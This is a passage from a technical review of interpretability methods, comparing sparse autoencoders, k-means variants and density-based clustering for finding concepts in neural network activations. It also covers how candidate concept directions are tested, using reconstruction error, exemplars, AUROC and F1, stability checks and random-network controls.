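An ordinary TopK autoencoder that started from the centroids was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. In a further test on Pythia, two archetypal runs with different random starting atoms moved closer together, but more slowly than ordinary TopK runs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart was about 0.35 for the archetypal runs and 0.17 for TopK.

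Brzozowski and Chung also found that the public code did not subtract the mean from the activations, although the paper describes a step that would have. Leaving the mean in inflates the cosine similarities. On Pythia, subtracting it reduced the average similarity between different centroids from 0.36 to almost zero.

These small experiments used one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of a small language model, and did not try different settings. But the comparison with a TopK autoencoder that has the same starting point is the right one, and it doesn't support the claim that the hull itself produces the stability. Starting an ordinary autoencoder from centroids seems to give repeatable atoms with less computation, though two runs with the same start may agree only because they share its arbitrary features. A stronger test would compute new centroids from a different sample for each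 run.

The objection does not directly apply to the other advantages that Fel and colleagues report. On ResNet50, for instance, they found the atom most similar to the direction that the classifier uses for each class. With 32,000 atoms, the average similarity was 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 0.31 for TopK. The higher similarity might also come from the centroids, since the vectors for one class tend to cluster near the end of a classifier. Brzozowski and Chung did not run this test on the TopK autoencoder with a centroid start, so it's still unclear whether the hull raises the similarity any further.

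## How uneven density affects each method

Kim and colleagues said they chose bisecting k-means because they expected uneven density, with background vectors close together and vectors for parts such as a bird's beak spread out. They may well be right about the density, but whether it favours bisecting k-means depends on how the algorithm chooses which cluster to split next, which they don't report.

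### The claim and its later qualification

Kim and colleagues also say that an image model's activation space is far sparser than a language model's, because only small regions of a picture are meaningful. They did not measure density to check either claim.

Kim and colleagues are more cautious in their 2026 paper. They illustrate bisecting k-means with a drawing of dense and sparse regions, but they call the drawing a schematic and not "an empirical characterization of PFV density or geometry". They now defend the method with two arguments that don't depend on how density varies. The method reconstructed the activations of most ResNet50 layers more accurately than the alternatives did, with codes about as sparse, and its centroids are linked to real examples.

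### Measuring density

The distance r from an activation vector to its k-th nearest neighbour gives an estimate of the density around that vector. A ball of radius r contains k neighbours, so the estimate is proportional to k/r^d, where d is the number of dimensions that the data fill, which can be much smaller than the number of channels. For a fixed k, doubling r makes the estimated density 4 times lower if d = 2 and 1,024 times lower if d = 10.

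In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues used this kind of estimate on ResNet152, a deeper version of ResNet50. They took 90,000 photographs from 300 classes and treated a layer's whole output for each photograph as a single vector. They looked for density peaks, which are groups of vectors around a local maximum of density. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents the same kind of analysis and notes that it doesn't require compressing the vectors into a few dimensions first.

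The number of peaks changed from layer to layer. The raw pixels formed two large peaks, roughly light and dark images, and by layer 34 only one peak was left. Two large peaks appeared again at layer 97, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of man-made objects. They still held 97% of the images at layer 142. Over the next few layers they broke up, first into groups such as insects or four-wheeled vehicles, and finally into about one peak per class.

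At layer 34, a few images lay near the centre of the cloud and were close to almost all the others. One of them appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000 nearest-neighbour lists. Most of these images were simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background.

Density varies in a ResNet, but the pattern depends on the layer. Near the output, k-means can find groups that are separate, but at layer 34 the activations form one continuous cloud, which k-means has to cut somewhere. The central position of simple images fits the idea that plain backgrounds are dense. However, Doimo and colleagues used one vector per image, so their results can't show whether sky is denser than beaks within a layer. A direct test would compare neighbour distances at background and beak locations in photographs where people have outlined the parts.

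### Where k-means places its centroids

Even without that measurement, we can work out what k-means would do with such data. *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center* (2020) shows that, for squared distance and a very large number of centroids, the density of the centroids is proportional to the density of the data raised to the power d/(d + 2).

If the data have density p in a small region and the centroids have density q, each centroid covers a volume proportional to 1/q, so the typical squared distance to the nearest centroid is proportional to q^(−2/d). The region therefore contributes an amount proportional to p·q^(−2/d) to the total squared distance. In the best clustering, an extra centroid would reduce this total by the same amount wherever we put it, since otherwise we could improve the clustering by moving one. That reduction is proportional to p·q^(−(d+2)/d). Since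 it is the same everywhere, q is proportional to p^(d/(d+2)), which is the rule.

If one region is 64 times as dense as another, its centroids are 4 times as dense for d = 1, 8 times for d = 2 and 32 times for d = 10. Its clusters have 16, 8 and 2 times as many members, respectively. The quantity that stays constant is also proportional to the total squared distance within a cluster, so this total is about the same for every cluster in the best clustering.

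Suppose 90% of the vectors are background, with a mean squared distance of 0.1 from their own centre, and 10% are beaks, with a mean squared distance of 2.0 from theirs. For every 1,000 vectors, the total squared distance is 900 × 0.1 = 90 for the background and 100 × 2.0 = 200 for the beaks. If the two regions have the same shape and fill the same number of dimensions, d, the rule gives the beaks (200/90)^(d/(d+2)) times as many centroids as the background. With only 10% of the vectors, the beaks would get 60% of the centroids for d = 2 and 66% for d = 10.

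In many dimensions, the same difference in width produces a much larger difference in density. The beak region here is about 4.5 times as wide as the background region, and the background is 180 times as dense for d = 2 and about 29 million times as dense for d = 10. This outweighs the effect of the power d/(d + 2), which approaches 1 as d grows and so makes centroids follow the data more closely.

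If beaks were rare but no more varied than the background, with a mean squared distance of 0.1 for both groups, they would get 25% of the centroids for d = 2 and 14% for d = 10. Flat k-means therefore already gives a thinly filled region a larger share of the centroids than of the data, especially when the region is thin because its contents vary a lot. So uneven density is not a reason to prefer the bisecting version.

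### When the rule fails

The rule is based on Zador's theorem, which describes how the smallest achievable error falls as the number of centroids grows. *Local crystallization in three-dimensional quantization* (2026) traces the theorem from engineering papers of the late 1940s on one-dimensional signals to a complete proof by Graf and Luschgy. *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) gives an informal derivation for data that have a continuous density and lie within a bounded region. Activation vectors may not satisfy these conditions, and even if they do, k-means may not find the clustering with the smallest error.

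The rule's most doubtful condition is that there are enough centroids to make clusters small compared with the regions over which density changes. Cutting a single region in half along each of 14 dimensions takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 clusters, the size of the whole dictionary that Kim and colleagues used for the last layers of ResNet50. If the data fill many more than 14 dimensions, k-means can divide a region along only some of them.

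The rule also needs a single value of d. If background vectors fill 3 dimensions and beak vectors fill 20, we can't directly compare their densities, because one is measured in vectors per unit of 3-dimensional volume and the other in vectors per unit of 20-dimensional volume.

When there are few clusters, k-means tends to make them similar in size, as Xiong, Wu and Chen described. For example, suppose 1,000 vectors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on a line, and 10 more lie at 12. With K = 2, separating the small group gives a total squared distance to the centroids of about 8,330. Cutting the large group in half and adding the small group to the nearer half gives only about 2,280. K-means minimizes this total, so clusters of 500 and 510 vectors score better than the natural groups of 1,000 and 10. The small group then has no centroid of its own, because it belongs to a cluster made up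 almost entirely of other vectors.

### The splitting rule decides the matter

The splitting rule in bisecting k-means controls where new centroids go, so the pattern can differ from that of flat k-means. Suppose the algorithm has separated 900 background vectors from 100 beak vectors, with the same mean squared distances as before. Splitting the cluster with the most members divides the background vectors, while splitting the one with the largest total squared distance divides the beak vectors, whose total is 200 compared with 90 for the background.

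The difference grows as the splitting continues. If every split is even, the rule based on members divides the background into 16 clusters before it splits the beak cluster, because even an eighth of the background has more than 100 vectors. Until then, a single centroid represents every kind of beak.

After many even splits, each rule makes a different property roughly equal across clusters. The table shows the share of clusters that the beaks would eventually get, again assuming the two regions have the same shape.

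| Cluster to split next | What becomes equal | Beaks' share, d = 2 | Beaks' share, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most members | Number of vectors | 10% | 10% |
| Largest total squared distance | Total squared distance | 60% | 66% |
| Largest mean squared distance | Width | 95% | over 99.9% |

Splitting clusters by total squared distance distributes the centroids roughly as the best flat clustering would. Splitting by number of members makes the density of centroids follow the density of the data, which *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* also predicts when every centroid must represent the same number of vectors. Splitting by mean squared distance ignores how many vectors a cluster contains, so it could use almost the whole dictionary on the beaks or on a few scattered outliers.

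If Kim and colleagues split the largest cluster each time, as Steinbach and colleagues did, bisecting k-means would have given the beaks fewer centroids than flat k-means. If they split the cluster with the largest total squared distance, they could reasonably claim that the method suits the data, but flat k-means would suit it about as well. Anyone who uses bisecting k-means because of uneven density should therefore report the splitting rule, and ideally try more than one.

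### Rare concepts in a sparse dictionary

Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders also have a limited number of atoms, though they don't divide the space into clusters. Training tends to use the atoms where they reduce the average loss most.

Suppose a concept is present in 0.01% of activation vectors, always with length 5 and at right angles to everything else. An atom for it reduces the squared error by 25 whenever the concept appears, which averages to 25 × 0.0001 = 0.0025 over all vectors. Now suppose that another atom could refine a common concept, for instance by distinguishing two shades of sky, and that this reduces the squared error by only 0.05 in 20% of the vectors. Its average reduction is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, four times as much. If there is room for only one more atom, the one that distinguishes the shades of sky gives the lower average error.

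The rare concept would need to appear four times as often, or be twice as long, to match the shade of sky. A sparsity penalty adds to its disadvantage, because the atom for the rare concept adds a coefficient to the code, while an atom for a shade of sky can replace the general sky atom and leave the number of coefficients unchanged.

The rare concept also provides fewer examples to learn from. If it appears in 0.01% of vectors, a set of 50,000 contains about five examples. With training batches of 8,192 vectors, the size that Gerasimov and colleagues used, 44% of the batches would contain none.

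In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model, and found that rarer concepts only had their own latents in larger dictionaries. But a wider dictionary may not be a complete solution. Paulo and Belrose later found that wider dictionaries overlap less between training runs. A rare concept might therefore have a latent in one run and not in another.

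The calculation above resembles the one for k-means, because both multiply the number of vectors by a squared distance. But if beak vectors differ mainly in how strongly a beak is present, a sparse dictionary needs only one atom for them, while k-means needs several centroids unless we scale the vectors to length 1. If they differ because beaks come in many shapes, the dictionary may need many atoms too.

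### Changing the sample

One remedy is to change the data before running any of the methods. Kim and colleagues did this by sampling one location per image, weighted by its contribution to the classifier's output. Suppose that 45 of an image's 49 locations show sky and contribute 1 unit each, while 4 show a bird and contribute 15 units each. Weighted sampling picks a bird location 57% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform sampling.

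This weighting probably helps find beaks more than the choice of clustering algorithm does. It also helps sparse dictionaries. If it raises the frequency of the rare concept above from 0.01% to 0.1%, the concept's average saving rises from 0.0025 to 0.025, which is more than the saving from the second shade of sky. But it weakens the argument for bisecting k-means, because the sampling has already removed much of the background that was supposed to cause difficulty.

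However, weighting by contribution underrepresents properties that the layer encodes but the classifier hardly uses, even if they would help to explain how the layer works. The weights are also only as accurate as the estimated contributions. Weighting can't help much with a concept that few images contain, because there is only one vector per image. If one image in 10,000 shows a certain kind of beak, the sample of 50,000 can include it about five times at most.

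### Clustering by density

Another remedy is to use an algorithm that identifies dense regions instead of minimising squared distance. A simple version links any two vectors no farther apart than some cutoff and treats each connected group as a cluster. This can fail when density varies. For example, the nine points 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1, 1.1, 5, 6 and 7 form two tight groups and a loose one. No single cutoff separates all three, because the loose group stays together only if the cutoff is at least 1, and any cutoff of 0.7 or more merges the tight groups.

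K-means also fails here. With K = 3, the three natural groups have a total squared distance of 2.04. Merging the two tight groups and splitting the loose one lowers the total to 1.76, which is a better solution under the k-means objective.

OPTICS and HDBSCAN avoid the problem by considering many cutoffs at once. OPTICS visits the points in an order that keeps each step as short as possible, and records the length of every step. Starting from 0, the steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 3.9, 1 and 1. Each cluster appears as a run of steps that are short compared with the jumps next to it, even though the steps within the loose group are ten times as long as those within the tight groups. HDBSCAN builds a tree of the groups that form at different cutoffs and keeps the groups that last over a wide range of cutoffs. Both can leave isolated points unassigned, as noise.

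In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) chose OPTICS over k-means because OPTICS can handle varying densities and clusters that are not round. They worked on industrial inspection, where a classifier detects defects such as cracks in concrete. SPACE cuts each image into square patches and keeps the 10% that matter most to the classifier. It repeats each patch to fill a whole image, runs the result through the network, reduces the activations to 30 dimensions and clusters them.

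Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared SPACE with ACE, an older method that uses k-means, on three network designs with ten training runs each. For photographs of metal nuts, two versions of SPACE found a single concept, which matched the defect. The best version of ACE found about ten concepts, half of them meaningful. The researchers made these judgements themselves by looking at the example images.

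This is weak evidence for OPTICS in particular, because ACE also cuts its patches along colour boundaries, stretches them to full size and doesn't filter them by importance. In the concrete images, SPACE had discarded the background patches before clustering. A fair test would run OPTICS and k-means on the same patches. It would also count the concepts each method misses, since a method that returns only one concept can easily get a perfect score.

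Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, compared density-based clustering (HDBSCAN) with k-means more directly. They took activations from four vision transformers for a quarter of the ImageNet training images, and clustered image patches and class tokens separately. They wanted to compare layers and models, so they tested whether each layer's clusters were most similar to those in a neighbouring layer, as one would expect. They gave k-means the same number of clusters as HDBSCAN had found. The table shows the share of layers that passed.

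| Model | Patches, HDBSCAN | Patches, k-means | Class tokens, HDBSCAN | Class tokens, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CLIP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| DINO | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| MAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

HDBSCAN did better than k-means for class tokens. For patches, which are closer to PFVs, the two methods tied on two models and HDBSCAN had a small lead on the other two. The test measures consistency between layers, not whether people would find the clusters easier to understand.

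HDBSCAN also could not work on the original 768-dimensional vectors. Vielhaben and colleagues put its practical limit at about 50 dimensions, so they first compressed the vectors with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. UMAP doesn't fully preserve density, so the dense regions that HDBSCAN found may differ from those in the original vectors.

HDBSCAN classified a large share of the vectors as noise, which is a more serious problem for the beak example. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that some of this noise came from regions with too few samples, which might have formed clusters with more data. A broad, thinly filled beak region could be lost this way. K-means at least assigns every vector to a centroid, even if the fit is poor.

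Density-based clusters are also harder to turn into candidate directions because they can be long or curved, and the mean of a curved cluster may lie far from all its members. The mean of a ring, for example, is at its empty centre. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore describe a concept by its member vectors and score new vectors by how close they are to the group.

### What shape of region each autoencoder expects

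Two concepts can have the same number of vectors and the same mean squared distance but occupy regions of very different shapes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines which shapes suit each kind of sparse autoencoder. It considers the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A latent can pick out a concept cleanly only if this region can be made to match the one the concept occupies.

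| Autoencoder | Region where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | Concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| TopK | A set of pyramids | Concepts that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | A region around a chosen point | Concepts that lie at a distance from one another |

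Suppose three concepts occupy small regions around 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A ReLU latent can't be active only for the middle concept, because if it is active at 2 but not at 1, it must also be active at 3. Hindupur and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version of this with artificial clusters at different distances from zero. They scored each latent with F1, which combines the share of a concept's vectors that it detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 for one that it couldn't.

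Whether this is a fault depends on what the length of an activation vector means. A ReLU latent behaves correctly if vectors of length 1, 2 and 3 represent the same concept at increasing strength, but it can't isolate the middle one if they represent three different concepts. Hindupur and colleagues cite work on recurrent networks in which a feature's meaning depends on its magnitude, so the second case can occur, though it is unclear how common it is in large models.

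TopK has a different problem, because it uses the same number of latents for every vector. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters with similar total variance in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and explained more than 80% of the variance in nearly all the clusters.

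If beak vectors vary in 60 ways and sky vectors in 6, a TopK autoencoder with k = 32 can reconstruct the sky vectors almost perfectly and still lose much of what distinguishes one beak from another. The average error over all vectors may be low if most of them are sky vectors. Reporting the error separately for different kinds of input would reveal the problem.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, a method between a sparse autoencoder and k-means. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation vector to every prototype, multiplies it by −λ (here a scale factor, not a penalty weight) and applies sparsemax, which produces non-negative coefficients that sum to 1. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.4 and 2, the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0) for λ = 1 and (1, 0, 0) for λ = 5. The second code amounts to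 assigning the vector to its nearest centroid, as k-means does.

SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. On DINOv2 activations for 15,000 photographs from ten classes, its best latents matched the classes more closely than those of the other designs, and it identified four classes perfectly. These results are promising, but the DINOv2 dictionary had only 200 atoms for vectors of 768 numbers, and the ten classes never overlap. This setting favours a method that resembles clustering. Hindupur and colleagues say they studied only mutually exclusive concepts and don't consider SpaDE the best choice for every purpose.

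Uneven density may still cause problems for SpaDE. Two prototypes can both be active only if their squared distances to the vector differ by less than 1/λ. Because the whole layer shares a single λ, a vector might activate many prototypes where they are close together and only one where they are far apart.

### Concepts that fill curves and surfaces

Some concepts, such as temperature, colour and year, have values that change gradually. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents these concepts. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one such value and collected the activations from one layer. The activations formed smooth shapes, known as manifolds, such as a loop for the days of the week.

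The model also seems to use these shapes. Bhalla and colleagues moved gradually from the centroid of one day's activations towards the centroid of the next day's, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's possible answers changed smoothly along the way. So the points between two centroids also have meaning, which isn't obvious from a list of clusters or separate directions.

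A sparse autoencoder can represent such a shape in several ways. A loop lies in a plane, and three atoms are enough to reach every point of a plane without negative coefficients. The autoencoder can always use the same small group of atoms for the loop, which Bhalla and colleagues call capturing the manifold. It can also give each stretch of the loop its own atoms, with hardly any overlap, which they call shattering. Dilution is the intermediate case, where many atoms overlap but no small group covers the whole shape.

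They first tested this on artificial data made by adding together a few of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. TopK autoencoders with 512 latents captured the shapes best with about four active latents. The shapes shattered with fewer active latents and became diluted with many more. So the number of active latents matters here too, and the best number depends on shapes that a researcher doesn't know in advance.

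Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder, including ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka designs, on 500 million tokens of Llama's activations. On average, the autoencoders needed far more latents to rebuild a manifold than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. Each of these latents made some sense on its own, but none represented the full year.

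This is another possible reason two training runs find different latents. A loop can be cut into stretches in many equally good ways, just as many sets of directions can describe the plane in the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. It also suggests that some of the extra latents in a wide dictionary go to finer pieces of common manifolds rather than to rare concepts.

Researchers can try to regroup the pieces after training. Grouping them by the directions of their atoms didn't work well, because atoms for neighbouring stretches need not point the same way. Grouping them by which latents tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked better. Bhalla and colleagues recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias this way, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, they compared the grouping methods on only three concepts with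 three latents each, and describe the approach as a workaround.

Density can also vary along a manifold. Suppose years are evenly spaced along a curve, and recent years appear 64 times as often in the training texts as years two centuries earlier. On this one-dimensional curve, k-means would place about four times as many centroids on the recent stretch as on an equally long stretch of the earlier years. A sparse autoencoder would probably also assign more atoms to the recent stretch, because improving the reconstruction of common vectors reduces the average loss more than doing so for rare ones. Both methods would then divide recent years more finely, even if the model distinguishes all years equally well.

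## Testing whether a candidate direction is a concept

An algorithm set to find 16,384 directions will return that many even if the activations are pure noise, so researchers have to test the candidates. It makes sense to start with the quickest tests, because a dictionary that fails them probably isn't worth hours of looking at examples.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

For an activation vector x and its reconstruction x̂, the relative reconstruction error is

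‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖.

Researchers usually report the average error over many vectors. The error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 when the reconstruction is the zero vector, so a method with an error above 1 does worse than always outputting zeros. In the earlier example where an encoder's code turned (1.2, 1.6) into (3.6, 2.8), the error is 1.34.

An error above 1 means that something is wrong with the codes. A code of all zeros gives an error of 1 and is always available to the Lasso, so the Lasso's error never exceeds 1, however bad the atoms are. Kim and colleagues reported in 2026 that sparse autoencoders had errors above 1 on six of eight ResNet50 layers. In such cases, computing Lasso codes with the same atoms can show whether the encoder is at fault. If these codes reconstruct the vectors well, the atoms are usable and the problem is in the encoder. One possible cause is that the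 program scales the activations or subtracts their mean during training but not during testing.

A large offset shared by all the vectors makes the relative error misleadingly low. Replacing both (10, 1) and (10, −1) with their mean, (10, 0), gives an error of only 10%, although it removes everything that distinguishes the two vectors. The explained variance is 0, because it measures the error against the vectors' distance from their mean. Reporting both numbers is therefore safer.

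The zero-coefficient ratio measures sparsity as the fraction of a code's K coefficients that are zero, where K is the number of atoms in the dictionary. A ratio of 0.995 means about 82 active atoms in a dictionary of 16,384, but only about 10 in a dictionary of 2,048. Small differences matter when the ratio is close to 1, since going from 0.990 to 0.995 halves the number of active atoms. Two methods' errors are comparable only if their codes use similar numbers of atoms.

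A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that generated them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on them with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions.

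Korznikov and colleagues also made some directions up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, so a low average error is especially weak evidence that a design has found rare concepts. Each direction in these data was active independently of the others, which is unlikely in a real network.

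### Looking at exemplars

The usual next step is to look at the inputs that extend furthest along a direction or lie nearest to a centroid. This is quick and often suggests a name for the candidate, but one exemplar is not enough. In their 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues found a direction in ResNet50 that mattered for recognising a junco, a small bird, but whose nearest exemplar was a girl's head. The ten nearest exemplars showed the round heads of various objects, and a round head is a much more plausible cue for a junco.

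Ten exemplars can still make a direction look more like a single concept than it is. Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 image patches. The 500 strongest show dogs' noses, and the other 9,500 show various other dark, round things. A researcher who saw only the top ten would name the latent "dog's nose", which is right for 5% of the patches. Even a random direction can have a convincing top ten, because the vectors that extend furthest along it may all come from one tight cluster.

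Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured how much more reliably the strongest tokens on a concept's direction indicate the concept than the other tokens do. They used images and texts with the parts that show a concept labeled, and computed how far each token's vector extends along the concept's direction. The values for tokens with and without the concept overlapped a great deal. For one set of images, they set a threshold that only 2% of tokens from images without the concept exceeded. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that showed the concept exceeded it. The very strongest tokens did reliably indicate the concept, so displaying only those tokens hides most of the overlap.

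A better display shows examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Korznikov and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders on CLIP, showing images at the top of each latent's range and at its 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles. They compared trained autoencoders with ones that had random weights. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and trained latents were not always clearly different from random ones. Including inputs that nearly activate the latent also helps, as does mixing in exemplars from random directions without telling the judges which are which.

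When there are tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually use a language model to judge them. Korznikov and colleagues showed a model up to 15 of the text passages that activated a latent most strongly and asked it for a short description. A separate copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 test passages activated the latent. Half of them did, at varying strengths. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

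This test covers weak activations as well as strong ones, but the passages that don't activate the latent are random, which makes them easy to tell apart from the ones that do. If a latent fires only on citations of court cases, the description "legal text" would still get a high score, because few random passages are about law. Including legal passages without citations would show that the description is too broad.

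### Tracing a latent back to pixels

In a convolutional network such as ResNet50, where a latent fires is a reasonable guide to which part of the image caused it to fire. A vision transformer mixes information from the whole image, so the patch where a latent fires most strongly can be irrelevant to why it fired. Kim and colleagues found that this was rare in the early layers of CLIP's image model, except for latents on the class token, and more common in the later layers.

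Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE), a method from 2026, maps how much each part of an image contributed to a latent's coefficient on that image. It starts from the coefficient and works backwards through the autoencoder's encoder and each layer of the vision transformer. At every step, a method called AttnLRP divides the coefficient among the numbers that contributed to it.

One latent, which Kim and colleagues named "Despair", fired most strongly on an irrelevant patch of background, but its map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The maps also made sense of "Three", the earlier example of a latent active at seemingly arbitrary patches. They highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in a second, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. CAFE also works for latents of the class token. For one of these, the maps highlighted green areas all over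 the image.

Kim and colleagues checked the maps with an insertion test. They added patches to a blank image in order of their contribution and recorded how quickly the latent's coefficient returned. It generally returned faster than when they began with the patches where the latent was strongest. The highlighted patches therefore help activate the latent.

More than one name can fit the same maps. Spilled pills fit "despair", but they also fit "medicine" or "small scattered objects". "Three" is more convincing because the evidence looks different in each image and only the number stays the same. One could test either name by editing the images, for example by removing one of the three objects or putting the pills back in their bottle.

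### Detecting labelled concepts

If people have labelled which inputs contain a concept, a researcher can use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a candidate direction detects it. AUROC is the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher reading than a random input without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If three inputs with the concept have readings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three without it have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the input with the concept has the higher reading in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

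F1 requires a threshold above which the concept counts as present. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the candidate detects. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a beak, and a candidate direction fires on 120 images, 90 of which contain a beak. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.82.

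AUROC and F1 can disagree when a concept is rare. If 10 tokens in 100,000 have the concept and all of them have higher readings than 99% of the others, the AUROC is at least 0.99. But a threshold low enough to catch all ten might also let in 1,000 false detections, which gives a precision of 1% and an F1 of about 0.02. F1 also depends on how common the concept is, so values from different datasets aren't directly comparable. Answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 0.18 if a tenth of the inputs have the concept and 0.67 if half do.

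An image or a text has many tokens, so a test also needs a way to combine their readings. Goldberg and colleagues found that taking the highest reading worked best. On everyday photographs, with directions learned from labels in the model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, this gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over the tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly whether the concept was present. For most concepts, detection was best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded. The threshold made little difference for sparse autoencoder latents, probably because their training already encourages sparse activity.

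A method that proposes thousands of candidates is likely to produce some that match a label by chance. Suppose we have 20 images with a concept and 20 without, and 16,384 candidates whose readings are unrelated to the concept. Their AUROCs would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best would reach about 0.85 by chance. With 1,000 images of each kind, the best would reach only about 0.55. Choosing the candidate on one set of examples and reporting its score on another avoids this inflation. Goldberg and colleagues did this for the threshold and the layer, since choosing these on the test data also inflates the score.

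Activations for sports articles and cooking articles probably differ in many directions at once, so some of 16,384 random directions will separate them even on new examples. A fair test therefore also compares the candidate with the best of an equally large set of random directions, chosen by the same procedure.

### Rebuilding the dictionary

The stability test that Paulo and Belrose ran on sparse autoencoders works for any of the methods. A researcher rebuilds the dictionary with another random seed, matches directions one to one between the two dictionaries and reports the cosine similarity of each pair.

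Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a simpler measure on artificial data with known directions. For each known direction, they found the highest similarity to any learned atom, then averaged these values. When this measure is used to compare two runs, several atoms in one run may match the same atom in the other, which can hide missing directions. Suppose one run finds (1, 0), (0.98, 0.2) and (0, 1), and another finds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every atom in the first run has a close match in the second, with an average similarity of 0.99. But the first two atoms both match (1, 0), and the best one-to-one matching averages only 0.66.

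It also helps to know how similar the atoms would be by chance. With two sets of 16,384 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, a direction's best match in the other set has a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Chance similarity can be much higher for real activations, because they fill the space unevenly and because not subtracting their mean raises all the similarities. Matching the dictionary with an equal number of randomly chosen activation vectors gives an estimate.

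Changing the sample of activations along with the seed makes the test stricter. It is essential for algorithms that use no random numbers, because they always produce the same dictionary from the same data. A direction that recurs across samples may still reflect a quirk of the dataset, such as a watermark on many of the photographs. Some unstable directions may also be meaningful, like the earlier latent for Supreme Court citations.

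### The same method on a random network

If a method finds equally good "concepts" in a network that has learned nothing, its scores don't show that it has found what a trained network learned. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the activations of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
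- the model before any training
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same kind of random model, but with the trained vectors for the input tokens
- a trained model that received fresh random numbers in place of each input token, so the same word never looked the same twice

They then picked 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. To score a description, they marked tokens in a text and asked a language model which marks correctly showed where the latent fires. The trained and random models had scores much closer to each other than to the version with random inputs. Reconstruction was also broadly similar for the trained and random models. The scores barely depended on the quality of the autoencoder. On a model with 1 billion parameters, very small autoencoders with only four active latents reconstructed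 the activations clearly worse but had similar description scores.

One possible explanation is that a random layer keeps much of the structure of its input. If a vector is the sum u₁d₁ + u₂d₂, multiplying it by any matrix W gives u₁Wd₁ + u₂Wd₂, which has the same code (u₁, u₂) but different atoms (Wd₁, Wd₂). If the vectors for words already have a sparse structure, some of it may remain after many layers of random weights.

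Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* replied that the scores were similar because random models still produce latents that fire on a single word. A latent that fires only on "tasks" is easy to describe, and a language model can easily predict where it will fire. The thread also quotes an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder on their one-layer model with random weights. They found many latents that fired on single tokens, but couldn't make much sense of the others.

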